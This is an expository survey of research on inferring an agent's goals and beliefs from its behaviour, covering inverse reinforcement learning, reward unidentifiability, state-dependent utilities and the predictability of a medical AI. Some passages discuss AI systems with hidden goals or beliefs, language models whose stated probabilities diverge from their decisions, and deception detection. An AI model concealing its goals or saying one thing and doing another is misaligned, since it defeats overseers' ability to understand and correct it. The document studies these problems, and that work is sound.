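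When nobody knows what goal a system might have, researchers can search a class of utility functions for the one that best predicts its behaviour. MacDermott's team tried this in a simulated world of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, but there is a cliff along the top edge and a wind that sometimes blows the agent a square too far upwards. As the team made the agent's moves more random, its scores fell towards zero, both for the true reward and for the best function the search found.

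They then made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four. The score for the true reward fell, because more policies now did well and success was weaker evidence of a goal. The score for the best function in the search stayed high. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a function that rewarded only those squares predicted its path better than the true reward did. An observer who trusted the best-fitting function would have thought the agent had a narrower goal than the one it was built to pursue.

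The team also proved that some means look at least as much like goals as the ends they serve. If a machine can affect the number of paperclips only through the amount of steel it obtains, its score for steel must be at least as high as its score for paperclips. MacDermott and his co-authors see this as an advantage, because observers can find evidence of a distant goal without waiting for the result. But it also means the measure cannot show whether such a machine wants paperclips or just steel.

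### Whether the measure is objective

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a goal-directedness score shows only how well a formal model fits the system it describes.

In some of their examples, the agent cannot affect whether its goal is met. A mouse may be looking for cheese in a grid that has none. A stone that craves cheese cannot move. A mouse that collects black holes ends up in the hole whichever way it walks. In each case, random behaviour is indistinguishable from the best possible behaviour. MacDermott's measure gives the first two a score of 0, and the third as well if only the final destination counts.

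Rajcic and Søgaard object that 0 is also the highest possible score in a grid without cheese, so every behaviour there counts as equally goal-directed. The objection is weaker if the score is read as evidence, because a grid without cheese provides no evidence about a desire for cheese and should therefore score 0. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that technical problems like these could easily be fixed. One approach, from Tom Everitt and his colleagues, first measures an agent's capabilities and then how much of them it uses for the task.

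Their objection about granularity is harder to answer. The mouse might want this particular piece of cheese, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger. It might want to eat now, or to claim the cheese and eat it later. In general, it is hard to tell a goal from the same goal with one more condition, such as winning a tennis match and winning it in under an hour. If every trial offers the mouse a single piece of cheddar, "get cheddar" and "get cheese" lead to the same predictions and receive the same score. Trials with cheddar on one side and brie on the other would separate these two goals, but wouldn't show whether the mouse wants to eat the cheddar or merely have it.

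A defender of the measure can reply that it is explicitly relative to a candidate goal. MacDermott and his co-authors define it with respect to a utility function or a chosen set of variables, and warn that the score depends heavily on that choice. Once the choice is made, though, the score is the same whoever calculates it. If a mouse goes towards the cheese exactly half the time, wherever the cheese is, its score for wanting cheese is 0.

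This reply seems right as far as it goes. It involves conceding that a system has no single degree of goal-directedness, and that no calculation can tell researchers which candidates to try. A mouse may score 0 for cheese and very high for a patch of shade that nobody thought to include. The measure can only compare candidates that somebody has named, in situations somebody has set up.

Rajcic and Søgaard raise another difficulty with agents that respond to one another. Suppose two mice compete for the same cheese, and the first sees the second walk away from it. The second mouse may be bluffing, or may have a poor sense of smell. To decide what to do, the first mouse has to know how the second makes its decisions, which may depend on what the second expects the first to do. Methods from game theory can handle small cases, but the work grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.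 Rajcic and Søgaard would prefer researchers to study how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations of many agents.

### A useless key

Researchers could give a language model a test much like the robot's. They could ask it to find its way past walls to a destination in a grid, then give it a mirror image of the same grid. Mirroring has a similar role to the lens. It keeps the task equally hard but reverses left and right, so a model that had only learned to go right would fail.

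Suppose the grid also contains a key that opens nothing, and the model often leaves the shortest path to pick it up. Careless moves would be more evenly spread, so a utility function that counts only reaching the destination would miss a systematic part of the model's behaviour.

The model might take the detours because it assigns some utility to the key itself. It might instead assign utility only to reaching the destination, but believe that a key will probably open something on the way, as keys do in most games and stories. Or it might have picked up a habit of collecting keys from its training text and follow it much as the robot follows its rule about blue. An experimenter could tell the model that the key opens nothing. If the detours stopped, that would support the second explanation. If they continued, the other two would remain possible, but the model might also have ignored what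 it was told.

Examining a system's internals could help decide between such explanations. MacDermott and colleagues think that reverse-engineering a network's algorithm might reveal which variables it pursues, and whether it would still pursue them in unfamiliar conditions. A more modest method is to train a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity. According to Rajcic and Søgaard, Xu and Rivera trained probes to recognise whether a network had learned from sparse or dense feedback, on the assumption that sparse feedback produces goal-directedness. If that assumption is wrong, such probes can't reliably detect goal-directedness.

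Probes also don't solve the problem of granularity. Finding a representation of the key's position inside the network would show that the model tracks the key, but not whether getting the key is a goal in itself. Alexander's robot is much easier to inspect. Its program contains a threshold for blue and an instruction to fire, and nothing in it represents what happens after the shot.

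## A machine with two buttons and the limits of inferring its goal

An engineer who has read a machine's entire program may still be unable to identify its goal. Stuart Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* gives the example of a machine with a left button, a right button and a switch that only an outsider can use. The machine presses one button each turn, starting with the left, and changes buttons whenever the outsider flips the switch. After a fixed number of turns, it shuts down.

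### Three readings of one program

Suppose the machine runs for 10 turns, and the outsider flips the switch after the fourth turn and again after the seventh. The machine presses the left button seven times and the right button three times. Armstrong suggests three natural accounts of what it wants:

| What the machine wants to press | What the switch does | Presses that serve the goal |
|---|---|---|
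| The left button | Forces the machine to act against its goal | 7 of 10 |
| The right button | Frees the machine to pursue its goal | 3 of 10 |
| Whichever button the switch selects | Changes what the machine wants | 10 of 10 |

He compares the switch to forced brain surgery in the first case, release from tiresome social duties in the second, and a change in what gives pleasure in the third. The program only specifies which button to press in each switch position, so it fits all three accounts. One reader pointed out that it also fits a machine that likes pressing either button.

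How someone would try to help the machine depends on which account they accept. A helper who accepts the first would stop the outsider from touching the switch. One who accepts the second would flip the switch before the first turn and then lock it. On the third account, the machine needs no help.

In the discussion of *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, another reader objected that the question has no answer because the machine has no goal. A retractable pen also behaves differently after somebody presses a button, but nobody tries to infer a goal from that. Armstrong replied that many human values resemble the machine, because considerations that may be unrelated to those values can sway them. The reader seems right about the machine, which doesn't predict anything or compare outcomes. But people do have preferences, and someone trying to infer them must still decide which influences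 change a person's goals and which only interfere with them.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from an agent's behaviour. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe what they believe is its largest published application. Researchers used 110 million trips from Google Maps to estimate how travellers weigh time, distance, safety and scenery, and the resulting recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. Economists developed similar methods independently. One team inferred the preferences of Danish car owners and used them to predict the effects of tax rates that Denmark had never tried. Both fields assume that people choose rationally given their beliefs.

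Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the problem formally in 2000. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate their main theorem, which says that a policy *π* is optimal for a reward function *R* if and only if, for every action *a*,

(*P*<sub>π</sub> − *P*<sub>a</sub>)(*I* − *γP*<sub>π</sub>)⁻¹*R* ≥ 0.

Here *R* lists the reward for each state, *γ* is the discount applied to each step of delay, and *I* is the identity matrix. *P*<sub>π</sub> and *P*<sub>a</sub> give the probabilities of moving between states under the policy and under action *a*. The condition means the agent can never gain by taking a different action once and then returning to its policy.

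Suppose a machine in room A or B can stay or move to the other room, and it always goes to B and stays there. The condition then reduces to *R*(B) ≥ *R*(A). Rewards of 1 for A and 2 for B satisfy it, and so do 0 and 100. The two pairs differ only in scale and zero point, so they always lead to the same choices. Amin and Singh compare this to counting money in dollars or cents.

Rewards of 5 and 5 satisfy the condition too, because a machine indifferent between the rooms could do anything. No experiment can exclude complete indifference, so Amin and Singh require that a method find the reward function only when the agent is not indifferent to everything.

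### What more experiments can settle

Behaviour can also be ambiguous when the observer has seen the agent in too few environments. Amin and Singh give the example of an agent that always takes the shortest path through a maze to square *x*. It would take the same path whether it valued only *x* or also valued square *y*, but less. The experimenter can move the walls so that *x* is 11 steps away and *y* is 4. If the agent now settles at *y*, it places some value on *y*. If each step of delay reduces a reward's value by a fifth, *y* must be worth at least 0.8⁷, or about 21 per cent, of what *x* is worth.

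An experimenter who could rearrange the environment at will would need few experiments. In Amin and Singh's method, the experimenter first has the agent choose between pairs of states, many pairs at a time, to find the best and worst states. The experimenter then has the agent choose between each remaining state and gambles on those two, as von Neumann and Morgenstern did, halving the range of possible values each time. For 100 states and an accuracy of 1 per cent, about 21 experiments would be enough.

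Real experimenters have less freedom. Amin and Singh also simulated agents on a 10 by 10 grid where the experimenter could only build walls and the highest reward was 10. The best estimate from a single maze was off by more than 5, on average, for the square it misjudged most. Choosing each new maze to rule out as many reward functions as possible effectively reduced this error.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows exactly what unlimited data from one environment leaves undetermined about a reward function. One case it covers is an agent that usually takes the best action but sometimes makes mistakes, and makes worse mistakes less often. Two kinds of change to the reward function have no effect on this agent's behaviour.

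One is potential shaping, which gives each state *s* a bonus Φ(*s*) that the agent receives on arrival and pays back on leaving:

new reward = old reward + *γ*Φ(next state) − Φ(present state).

Suppose a machine buys steel and bends it into a clip, *γ* is 0.9, and holding steel carries a bonus of 5.

| | Reward for clips only | Reward with a bonus for steel |
|---|---|---|
| Buying steel | 0 | 4.5 |
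| Bending it into a clip | 10 | 5 |
| Keeping the steel for another step | 0 | −0.5 |
| Total for buying, then bending | 9 | 9 |
| Total for buying, then keeping for ever | 0 | 0 |

The second reward function appears to reward steel for its own sake, but the machine behaves the same way under both. This ambiguity is mostly harmless because potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal, even in a new environment.

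The other undetected change can do more damage. Suppose pulling a lever produces a clip half the time and scrap otherwise. A reward of 10 for a clip and 0 for scrap averages 5 per pull. So does a reward of 0 for a clip and 10 for scrap, and watching the machine in this factory would never show which reward it has. If an engineer then improves the press so that it makes a clip 90 per cent of the time, the first reward averages 9 per pull and the second averages 1. Skalse and his colleagues proved that such a change can make the inferred reward for an action take any value wherever the new environment works differently from the old one. Watching the machine both before and after the improvement could remove this ambiguity.

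An agent that never makes mistakes reveals even less about its utility function than one whose mistakes follow this pattern. How often an agent makes a mistake shows how much better one action is than another, just as changes of answer showed the gaps between a language model's utilities. A perfect paperclip maximiser would never choose the worse action, so an observer could not tell how much worse it was.

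Later work has extended these results without removing the ambiguity. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses an earlier result about agents that seek reward while keeping their actions as random as they can. For any list of how good each state is at each time, exactly one reward function produces both that list and the observed policy. So there are as many candidate reward functions as lists. The paper narrows them down by assuming that the true one has a simple structure, such as being zero almost everywhere.

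*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that potential shaping remains undetectable in much more general environments, including those with continuous states. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that this holds no matter how rich the data from a fixed environment is. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) shows that finding the exact reward function can be impossible in games with several players, and aims instead for one that leads to roughly the same strategic behaviour.

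All these results assume a known rule for how the agent turns rewards into actions. Skalse and his colleagues acknowledge that people rarely follow such a rule exactly.

### Planner and reward function

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who doesn't know that rule. They treat behaviour as the joint product of a reward function *R* and a planner *p*. The planner is whatever turns the reward function into a policy, including the agent's biases and mistakes, so the policy is *p*(*R*). An observer who sees only the policy has to work out both *p* and *R*.

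"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" proves that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always return the same policy. More experiments cannot help, since the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation.

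Three pairs of planner and reward function fit any policy whatsoever. Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate. For the machine with two buttons, they are:

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Ignores rewards and follows the program | 0 for everything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the button the program prescribes, 0 for the other |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the button the program prescribes, 0 for the other |

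The reward function in the middle row is the trivial utility function that made the blue-shooting robot a maximiser. The bottom row reverses both the planner and the reward function, and the two reversals cancel out. Reversing both parts of any other planner and reward function pair that fits the behaviour also gives a pair that fits.

A paperclip maximiser behaves exactly like an agent that wants as few paperclips as possible and always chooses wrongly. When North is expected to make 500 clips and South 600, the maximiser runs South because 600 is more. The minimiser should run North, but it always picks the worst option by its own standards, so it also runs South. Both would also give the same answer if asked what they wanted, because answering is part of the behaviour they share.

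If an engineer repaired the minimiser's planner without changing its goal, the machine would start getting rid of clips. Similarly, an AI system that inferred people's goals and pursued them more competently than people do could get those goals exactly backwards.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the danger by regret, which is how much less reward a policy earns than the best available policy would. They apply a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, who showed that whatever a helper does, some reward function gives it at least half of the worst possible regret. Suppose a helper must press one of two buttons, each with a reward between −1 and 1. The worst possible regret is 2, when the helper gets −1 and could have had 1. If it always presses left, its regret could be 2. If it tosses a coin, its expected reward is 0 when one button is worth 1 and the other −1, so its regret is 1.

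With ten buttons, no method of choosing can guarantee an expected regret below 1.8. These figures are worst cases for a helper that knows nothing about the reward function, and a helper with reasonable assumptions might usually do better.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

Scientists usually prefer the simplest explanation that fits their evidence, a principle known as Occam's razor. The degenerate pairs look contrived, so one might expect the principle to eliminate them. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and argue as follows:

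1. Take the shortest program for any pair that fits the behaviour. Suppose it has a million characters.
2. Add an instruction to apply the planner to the reward function. The result is a program for the policy.
3. Add another instruction that turns this policy into a planner which ignores rewards, and set every reward to 0.

If the added instructions take 200 characters, this degenerate pair needs at most 1,000,200 characters. The other two are just as easy to build, so all three are nearly as simple as the simplest possible pair. Reversing a pair takes only two minus signs, so we can barely distinguish a goal from its opposite by simplicity.

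These results have been proved only for programming languages in which the added instructions are short. Someone could design a language in which the single character 0 stands for a person's true planner and reward function, which would make the true pair the simplest of all. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable, but concede that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

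The proof also doesn't show whether the degenerate pairs are simpler than the true one. The true pair could be the million-character program in the first step. A common way of applying Occam's razor halves the probability of an explanation for every extra binary digit, so 200 extra characters would make a degenerate pair far less probable than the true one. To rule this out, Armstrong and Mindermann need what they label a conjecture, that any reasonable account of a person is considerably more complex than the simplest pair.

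They argue that a reasonable account must say how strong each bias is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what is rational also differ between cultures and can change within one person, as happened when researchers argued with people about their answers to Allais's problem. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple method of separating goals from mistakes without finding one.

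This evidence shows that a reasonable account of a person is complex, but a person's behaviour is complex too. The conjecture requires the account to be more complex than the behaviour alone, and the evidence for that is weaker.

The conjecture is least convincing for a paperclip maximiser. A list of everything it would do in every situation would be enormous, while a program that searches for the plan with the most clips could be short. Its real planner and real goal may well be the simplest description of its behaviour. Even then, the reversed pair would be only a few characters longer, and a difference that small can depend on the choice of language.

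The argument does not rule out separating physical laws from starting conditions, even though one could describe the history of the universe by an empty beginning and a law that lists every later event. Physicists can set up new starting conditions and see whether the same law still holds. An observer who already knows an agent's complete policy has no such experiment left to run.

Other measures of simplicity don't clearly do better. If the measure includes a program's running time, the planner that ignores rewards is as simple as before, because it only has to run the policy. Limiting only the reward function's complexity doesn't exclude that planner either, since its reward function is zero. The proof doesn't automatically apply to the complexity penalties engineers use in machine learning, but Rohin Shah, introducing Armstrong's post, thought it suggested that those penalties would fail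 too.

### Assuming that the agent is competent

Most inverse reinforcement learning avoids the problem by assuming that the agent is rational apart from random mistakes. For the machine with two buttons, assuming full rationality rules out the first two readings, because a machine whose only goal was left presses would not switch to the right button. It doesn't rule out a machine that gets equal reward from either button, for which any sequence of presses is perfect. It also doesn't rule out the trivial reward function, which makes the program's own policy perfect.

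For a paperclip maximiser, the assumption has good support. Observers could check its forecasts and engineering, and would soon learn that it doesn't choose at random. But the minimiser that always chooses wrongly would pass the same checks, because finding the worst plan takes just as much skill. To exclude it, observers must assume that the machine's skill serves its goal. This assumption is small and reasonable, since engineers normally keep designs that succeed at something and discard those that fail.

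A reader of Armstrong's post proposed also requiring the reward function itself to be simple. This would exclude the trivial reward function, which is as long as the policy it rewards. But the reader noticed that the two requirements together tend to pick out simple means instead of the real goal. For example, "get steel" is simpler than a full definition of a paperclip, and a competent paperclip maker is very good at getting steel.

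Human competence is much harder to check, because measuring how well people pursue their goals requires knowing the goals. Armstrong gives the example of a chess program that tries hard to keep its bishops. Its goal may be to keep them, or its goal may be to win and it overvalues bishops. The same ambiguity arises when someone puts off exercise every evening. An observer who assumes the person is nearly rational would conclude that they don't much want to exercise. If the real cause were a bias, watching for more evenings would only make the observer more confident in the wrong conclusion.

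An observer who assumes that people are rational will also mistake successful manipulation for a change of taste. If a misleading advertisement persuades people to buy a product, the observer will infer that they really like it. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that AI systems could make this mistake about people the systems themselves had influenced.

More accurate models of human error help. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites experiments in which a wrong model of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward function, and a better model reduced them. Researchers have built models of people who discount the future hyperbolically or who dislike risk. Others have tried to learn the model of behaviour from data (*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). Shah et al. (2019) did this, learning the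 planner and the reward function in separate steps, but met serious practical difficulties.

Skalse and Abate ask how wrong a model of human behaviour can be before it leads to wrong conclusions about a person's goals, and they give exact conditions for the standard models. They think no such model will ever be free of error.

### Assumptions that behaviour cannot supply

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring human goals requires normative assumptions about which goals are plausible or what counts as a mistake, and that observation alone cannot supply these assumptions. People evidently use them already, since they often agree about who is acting irrationally.

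Armstrong and one of his readers disagreed about how much has to be assumed. The reader described picking up a knife in his kitchen and making a sandwich, when he could have stabbed himself. Anyone who accepts that he did what he wanted can reject the reversed reward function at once. He argued that more examples like this would rule out more candidates and leave a much smaller proportion of harmful ones. Armstrong agreed that any particular candidate is easy to reject. But he expected so many others to remain, many of them simpler than the right one, that people would end up writing out the right one by hand.

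The reader is right that sensible assumptions are easy to find, and the title of Armstrong's post overstates the difficulty for anyone willing to make them. Armstrong's point still holds for unusual situations, where the examples provide little evidence and the remaining candidate goals imply different actions. He later described his research as an attempt to define the necessary assumptions in enough detail to make inverse reinforcement learning work.

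Inferring a paperclip maximiser's goal from its behaviour requires fewer assumptions than inferring a person's goals. Observers can assume that the machine has one fixed goal and that its skill serves this goal, then use experiments to test whether the goal is clips, steel or scrap. For people, observers must also assume which of many conflicting wishes are genuine, and experiments cannot settle that.

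### Knowing how the system works

An observer may have information beyond the machine's policy. If engineers built a paperclip maximiser from a search procedure and a separate utility function, they could read its goal from the utility function. They could also see whether the search picks the highest score or the lowest, which they could never learn from behaviour. A system that learned its behaviour in training may not have these separate parts. One participant in the discussion of Armstrong's post argued that if an agent was never made from a planner and a reward function, no division into the two is true, though some are more useful than others.

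Another reader suggested using evolution to identify a person's real goal. If flipping the switch made the person less likely to survive and have children, it did damage, and the earlier behaviour shows the real goal. Armstrong and Mindermann reject this kind of argument because human goals are certainly not the same as evolution's. Someone who uses contraception, for example, is not mistaken about what they want.

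They think it is more promising to examine how an agent reaches its decisions. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and only one possible pair of cards would give Bob a better hand, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls. Perhaps she wants money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants to charm Bob by letting him win, and his confidence has convinced her that he will. Both goals lead her to call, even though they are exact opposites on this hand.

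Armstrong and Mindermann write a short program for each version of Alice. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. The other estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below a half. An engineer who could read the program would know which Alice was playing, provided the quantity labelled as her chance of winning was labelled correctly. Nobody has labelled the quantities in a human brain. An observer without access to the program could wait for a hand in which Alice knew Bob's cards. Her choice would then show her goal, as long as she chose rationally.

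## A medical AI whose beliefs cannot be seen

Alice's call at the poker table would reveal her goal to an observer who knew what she believed about Bob's cards. An observer who doesn't know an agent's beliefs may be unable to tell what it wants, even if the agent conceals nothing and the observer knows that it always maximises expected utility.

### A trade at four to one

Suppose a machine is about to send a shipment to one of two warehouses, one dry and one damp, and doesn't yet know which. It can trade clips that join the shipment only if it goes to the damp warehouse for clips that join it only if it goes to the dry one. The machine will give up at most four damp clips for one dry clip. At least three different machines would trade at that rate:

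| Machine | Chance of dry | Chance of damp | Utility of a clip if dry | Utility of a clip if damp | Expected utility of a dry clip | Expected utility of a damp clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts clips | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Counts clip-years | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Strongly favours dry storage | 0.2 | 0.8 | 16 | 1 | 3.2 | 0.8 |

The clip counter values clips equally in both warehouses but expects the shipment to go to the dry one. The clip-year counter thinks the two warehouses are equally likely but values a clip in the dry one four times as much, because steel lasts four times as long there. Economists call this second kind of utility function state-dependent, because the value it gives to an outcome, here a clip, depends on which state of the world occurs. We can infer only the product of probability and utility from the trades, and many pairs of numbers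 have the same product.

*A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* gives the general rule. Pick any positive number *γ*(*s*) for each state *s*, then change the utilities *u* and probabilities *π* as follows:

new utility in state *s* = *u* / *γ*(*s*)

new probability of state *s* = *π*(*s*) × *γ*(*s*) / E(*γ*),

where E(*γ*) is the average of *γ* under the old probabilities. For the clip-year counter, let *γ* be 4 for dry and 1 for damp, so E(*γ*) is 2.5. The new probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2 and both utilities are 1, which turns it into the clip counter without changing a single choice. Baccelli (2021), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, describes infinitely many further representations, in which the numbers also depend on the act the agent chooses.

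Savage's theorem fixes a single set of probabilities only because it assumes that utility doesn't depend on the state. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) explains that ordinary choices can show whether some state-independent utility function fits an agent, but not whether that function is the agent's own. No such function would fit a machine that preferred steel clips in the dry warehouse and plastic ones in the damp one. One does fit the clip-year counter, because all its trades are consistent with the clip counter's utilities.

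The inferred probability also depends on the unit of measurement, as Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed in 1990 with an example about two currencies. If a clip lasts four years in the dry warehouse and one year in the damp one, a machine that trades four damp clips for one dry clip is also trading four damp clip-years for four dry ones. An observer who assumes that a clip is worth the same in both warehouses infers a 0.8 chance of the dry warehouse, while one who assumes that a clip-year is worth the same in both infers 0.5.

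Tsakas (2022) gives a human example in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*. A serious illness has paralysed a man, and his wife thinks he has a 10 per cent chance of recovering within a year. Money would mean more to her if he recovered, because they could spend it together. If it would mean three times as much, she would pay up to 25 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if he recovers. An observer who assumed that money meant the same to her either way would think she put his chances at 25 per cent. Tsakas adapted the story from letters between Savage and the mathematician Robert Aumann, in which Savage admitted that the problem was serious but said he would live with it until something better came along.

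Some early theorists denied that this was a problem, because all the possible pairs of beliefs and utilities predict the same bets. Tsakas replies that people want to know beliefs for other reasons. For example, an investor might ask a property expert about future house prices to guide her own investments, not to predict what the expert will buy.

The difference can also affect what a machine does. If both machines learn that a fair coin will choose the warehouse, the clip counter will trade one for one, while the clip-year counter will still give four for one. Only the clip-year counter has a reason to steer a shipment to the dry warehouse. But ordinary evidence doesn't tell them apart, because a report that doubles the odds of the dry warehouse makes both trade at eight to one.

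### Two models of the same patients

Hidden beliefs can make an agent unpredictable even when we know its goal. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) imagine a medical AI that chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1 and wants as many patients as possible to recover. Recovery also depends on blood pressure, which is either low or high. The AI has learned exactly how well each treatment works in its training hospital. It must now treat patients who also take a second drug, which keeps their blood pressure high.

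Two world models fit everything the AI and the observer have seen. Both divide patients into five equally common types, which nobody can observe directly:

| Type | Blood pressure without the second drug | Cure without the second drug | Cure with it, model A | Cure with it, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Treatment 1 | Treatment 1 | Treatment 1 |
| 2 | Low | Treatment 1 | Neither | Treatment 0 |
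| 3 | Low | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 | Treatment 0 |
| 4 | High | Either | Either | Either |
| 5 | Low | Neither | Treatment 1 | Treatment 0 |

Without the second drug, both models predict that treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and treatment 0 cures 40 per cent, so the AI prescribes treatment 1 whichever model it has. With the second drug, model A predicts cure rates of 80 per cent for treatment 1 and 20 per cent for treatment 0. Model B predicts 40 per cent for treatment 1 and 80 per cent for treatment 0, so an AI with model B would switch to treatment 0.

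The models match for patients of types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was high anyway, but differ for the other three types, because the training hospital never saw those patients with high blood pressure. More records from the same hospital would not resolve the difference.

If the observer is also unsure of the AI's goal, watching it choose may not reveal whether it has model A or model B. If it switches to treatment 0 for patients on the second drug, it may have model B and want them to recover. Or it may have model A and care less about recovery than about avoiding a side effect it expects from combining treatment 1 with the second drug.

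### When an observer can rule out a treatment

Bellot and colleagues call an AI "grounded" in an environment if its beliefs about the results of each decision match what happens there. Grounding is an assumption, though a reasonable one if the AI learned by trial and error in that environment.

An AI is weakly predictable in a new environment if an observer can rule out at least one decision because it would be a mistake under every world model that fits the observations. It is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all decisions but one. When the AI has only two treatments to choose from, the two conditions are equivalent.

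To rule out a treatment, the observer compares its best case with the other treatment's worst case. Patients whose blood pressure was already high keep the results they had in training. Nobody knows how the other patients would respond, so in the best case they all recover and in the worst case none do.

| | Worst case with the second drug | Best case with the second drug |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment 0 | 20% recover | 80% recover |
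| Treatment 1 | 40% recover | 100% recover |

Neither treatment's worst case beats the other's best case, so the observer can't rule out either.

Suppose a share *s* of the training patients had high blood pressure, and that treatments 1 and 0 cured shares *r*₁ and *r*₀ of them. If the AI knows nothing else about a new patient, the observer can rule out treatment 0 exactly when

*s* × (*r*₁ − *r*₀) > 1 − *s*.

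The condition requires treatment 1's advantage among patients who already had high blood pressure to outweigh everything that could have happened to the others. In the example, the left side is 0.4 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.2 and the right side is 0.6, so the condition fails. With the same cure rates, it would hold only if more than two thirds of the training patients had high blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues prove that whenever the condition fails, there are two world models that fit all the observations but support different decisions.

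### Weaker assumptions

The team also calculated how much lower the AI's expected utility for each treatment could be than for the other when the observer knows less. Without any observations, it could be lower by 1, the largest possible difference.

| What the observer can assume | Treatment 1 worse by up to | Treatment 0 worse by up to |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is grounded, and the second drug fixes blood pressure at high | 0.40 | 0.80 |
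| The same, but the AI's beliefs about the training hospital may be off by 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| The AI pursues its own measure of health, which is positive for at least 90% of patients who recover | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| There is no second drug, but 90% of patients have high blood pressure instead of 40% | 0.55 | 1 |
| Something about blood pressure has changed, but nobody knows what | 1 | 1 |

The figures in the second row come from random sampling, so the true limits may be slightly larger. Those in the fourth row are cautious estimates, so the AI may be more predictable than they suggest.

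The third row matters most for inferring goals. If the observer knows nothing about how the AI's own measure of health relates to recovery, both figures rise to 1, and the training records are no help in predicting what the AI will do next.

An AI might also notice only large differences in expected utility. The observer can then rule out a treatment only if the other treatment is better by more than some margin. The observer can narrow the range of possible world models by seeing the AI in several environments, or by knowing which hidden factors affect both blood pressure and recovery.

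These limits allow for every world model that fits the records, including implausible ones. A doctor might dismiss model B, in which the second drug turns patients whom only treatment 1 could cure into patients whom only treatment 0 can cure. An observer who excluded such models could make better predictions, but would be assuming that the AI also finds them implausible.

The same approach limits what an observer can learn about whether the AI thinks its decisions are unfair or harmful. On one definition, a decision is fair to a patient if the AI would expect the same result had the patient belonged to another group, such as the other sex. If 70 per cent of a group recover, the AI's behaviour fits a belief that anything from none to all of them would have recovered had they belonged to the other group. So an observer can never tell from behaviour alone whether the AI thinks its decision is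 unfair or nearly fair.

Behaviour reveals somewhat more about harm, which Bellot and colleagues measure by how much better off patients would have been under a default decision. In the training hospital, treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and treatment 0 cures 40 per cent. Choosing treatment 1 harms nobody if it cures everyone whom treatment 0 would have cured, but it harms 40 per cent of patients if the two treatments cure entirely different people.

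### Asking the agent

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes beliefs, desires and actions as a triad. An observer who can assume that a dog wants food can infer from its actions where it thinks the food is. With AI systems, both beliefs and goals are often uncertain, so many more combinations of the two could explain their actions. The obvious remedy is to find out the system's beliefs another way, for example by asking it.

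*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* reports an experiment that estimated how language models weigh missed cases against false alarms in four medical tasks, including the diagnosis of heart disease and diabetes. The researchers asked each model for the probability of illness and for its decision in separate conversations, then used both to make the estimate. Adding random errors of about 10 per cent to the stated probabilities changed the typical estimate by at most 2.5 per cent.

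A language model's stated probability may have little to do with its decisions. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, devised two tests for this that don't assume any particular utility function:

- Once the researchers know the stated probability, the decision should tell them nothing more about who is ill. Suppose a model gives many patients a 30 per cent chance of illness, but 40 per cent of those it diagnoses turn out to be ill and only 20 per cent of the others. The model then knows more than it says.
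- As the stated probability rises, the decisions should shift towards those that make more sense if the patient is ill.

The stated probabilities left out some of the information that the decisions revealed, though not much for the strongest models.

Passing both tests shows only that some nearly rational agent with those beliefs could have made the same decisions. A model could output 80 per cent whenever it acted on 50 per cent, and distort every other probability by the same rule. It would still pass, because its decisions would fit the stated probabilities if it were assigned different utilities, just as the clip-year counter's trades fit the clip counter's beliefs. Yamin and colleagues also have to exclude utility functions that depend directly on the patient's symptoms, because such functions could explain any decisions without beliefs about illness.

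Researchers could look for beliefs in a system's internals instead. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) judges an agent's behaviour against both its internal beliefs and the facts. An agent that heads for the wrong place may then count as pursuing its goal with mistaken beliefs about its surroundings.

### Changing what the agent knows

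An experimenter could instead give the agent a belief. When researchers in the medical experiment told the language models the true probability of illness, the models' decisions became much more consistent. In the stronger of the two GPT-5 settings, the share of decisions that matched the fitted preferences rose from 74.6 to 99.2 per cent.

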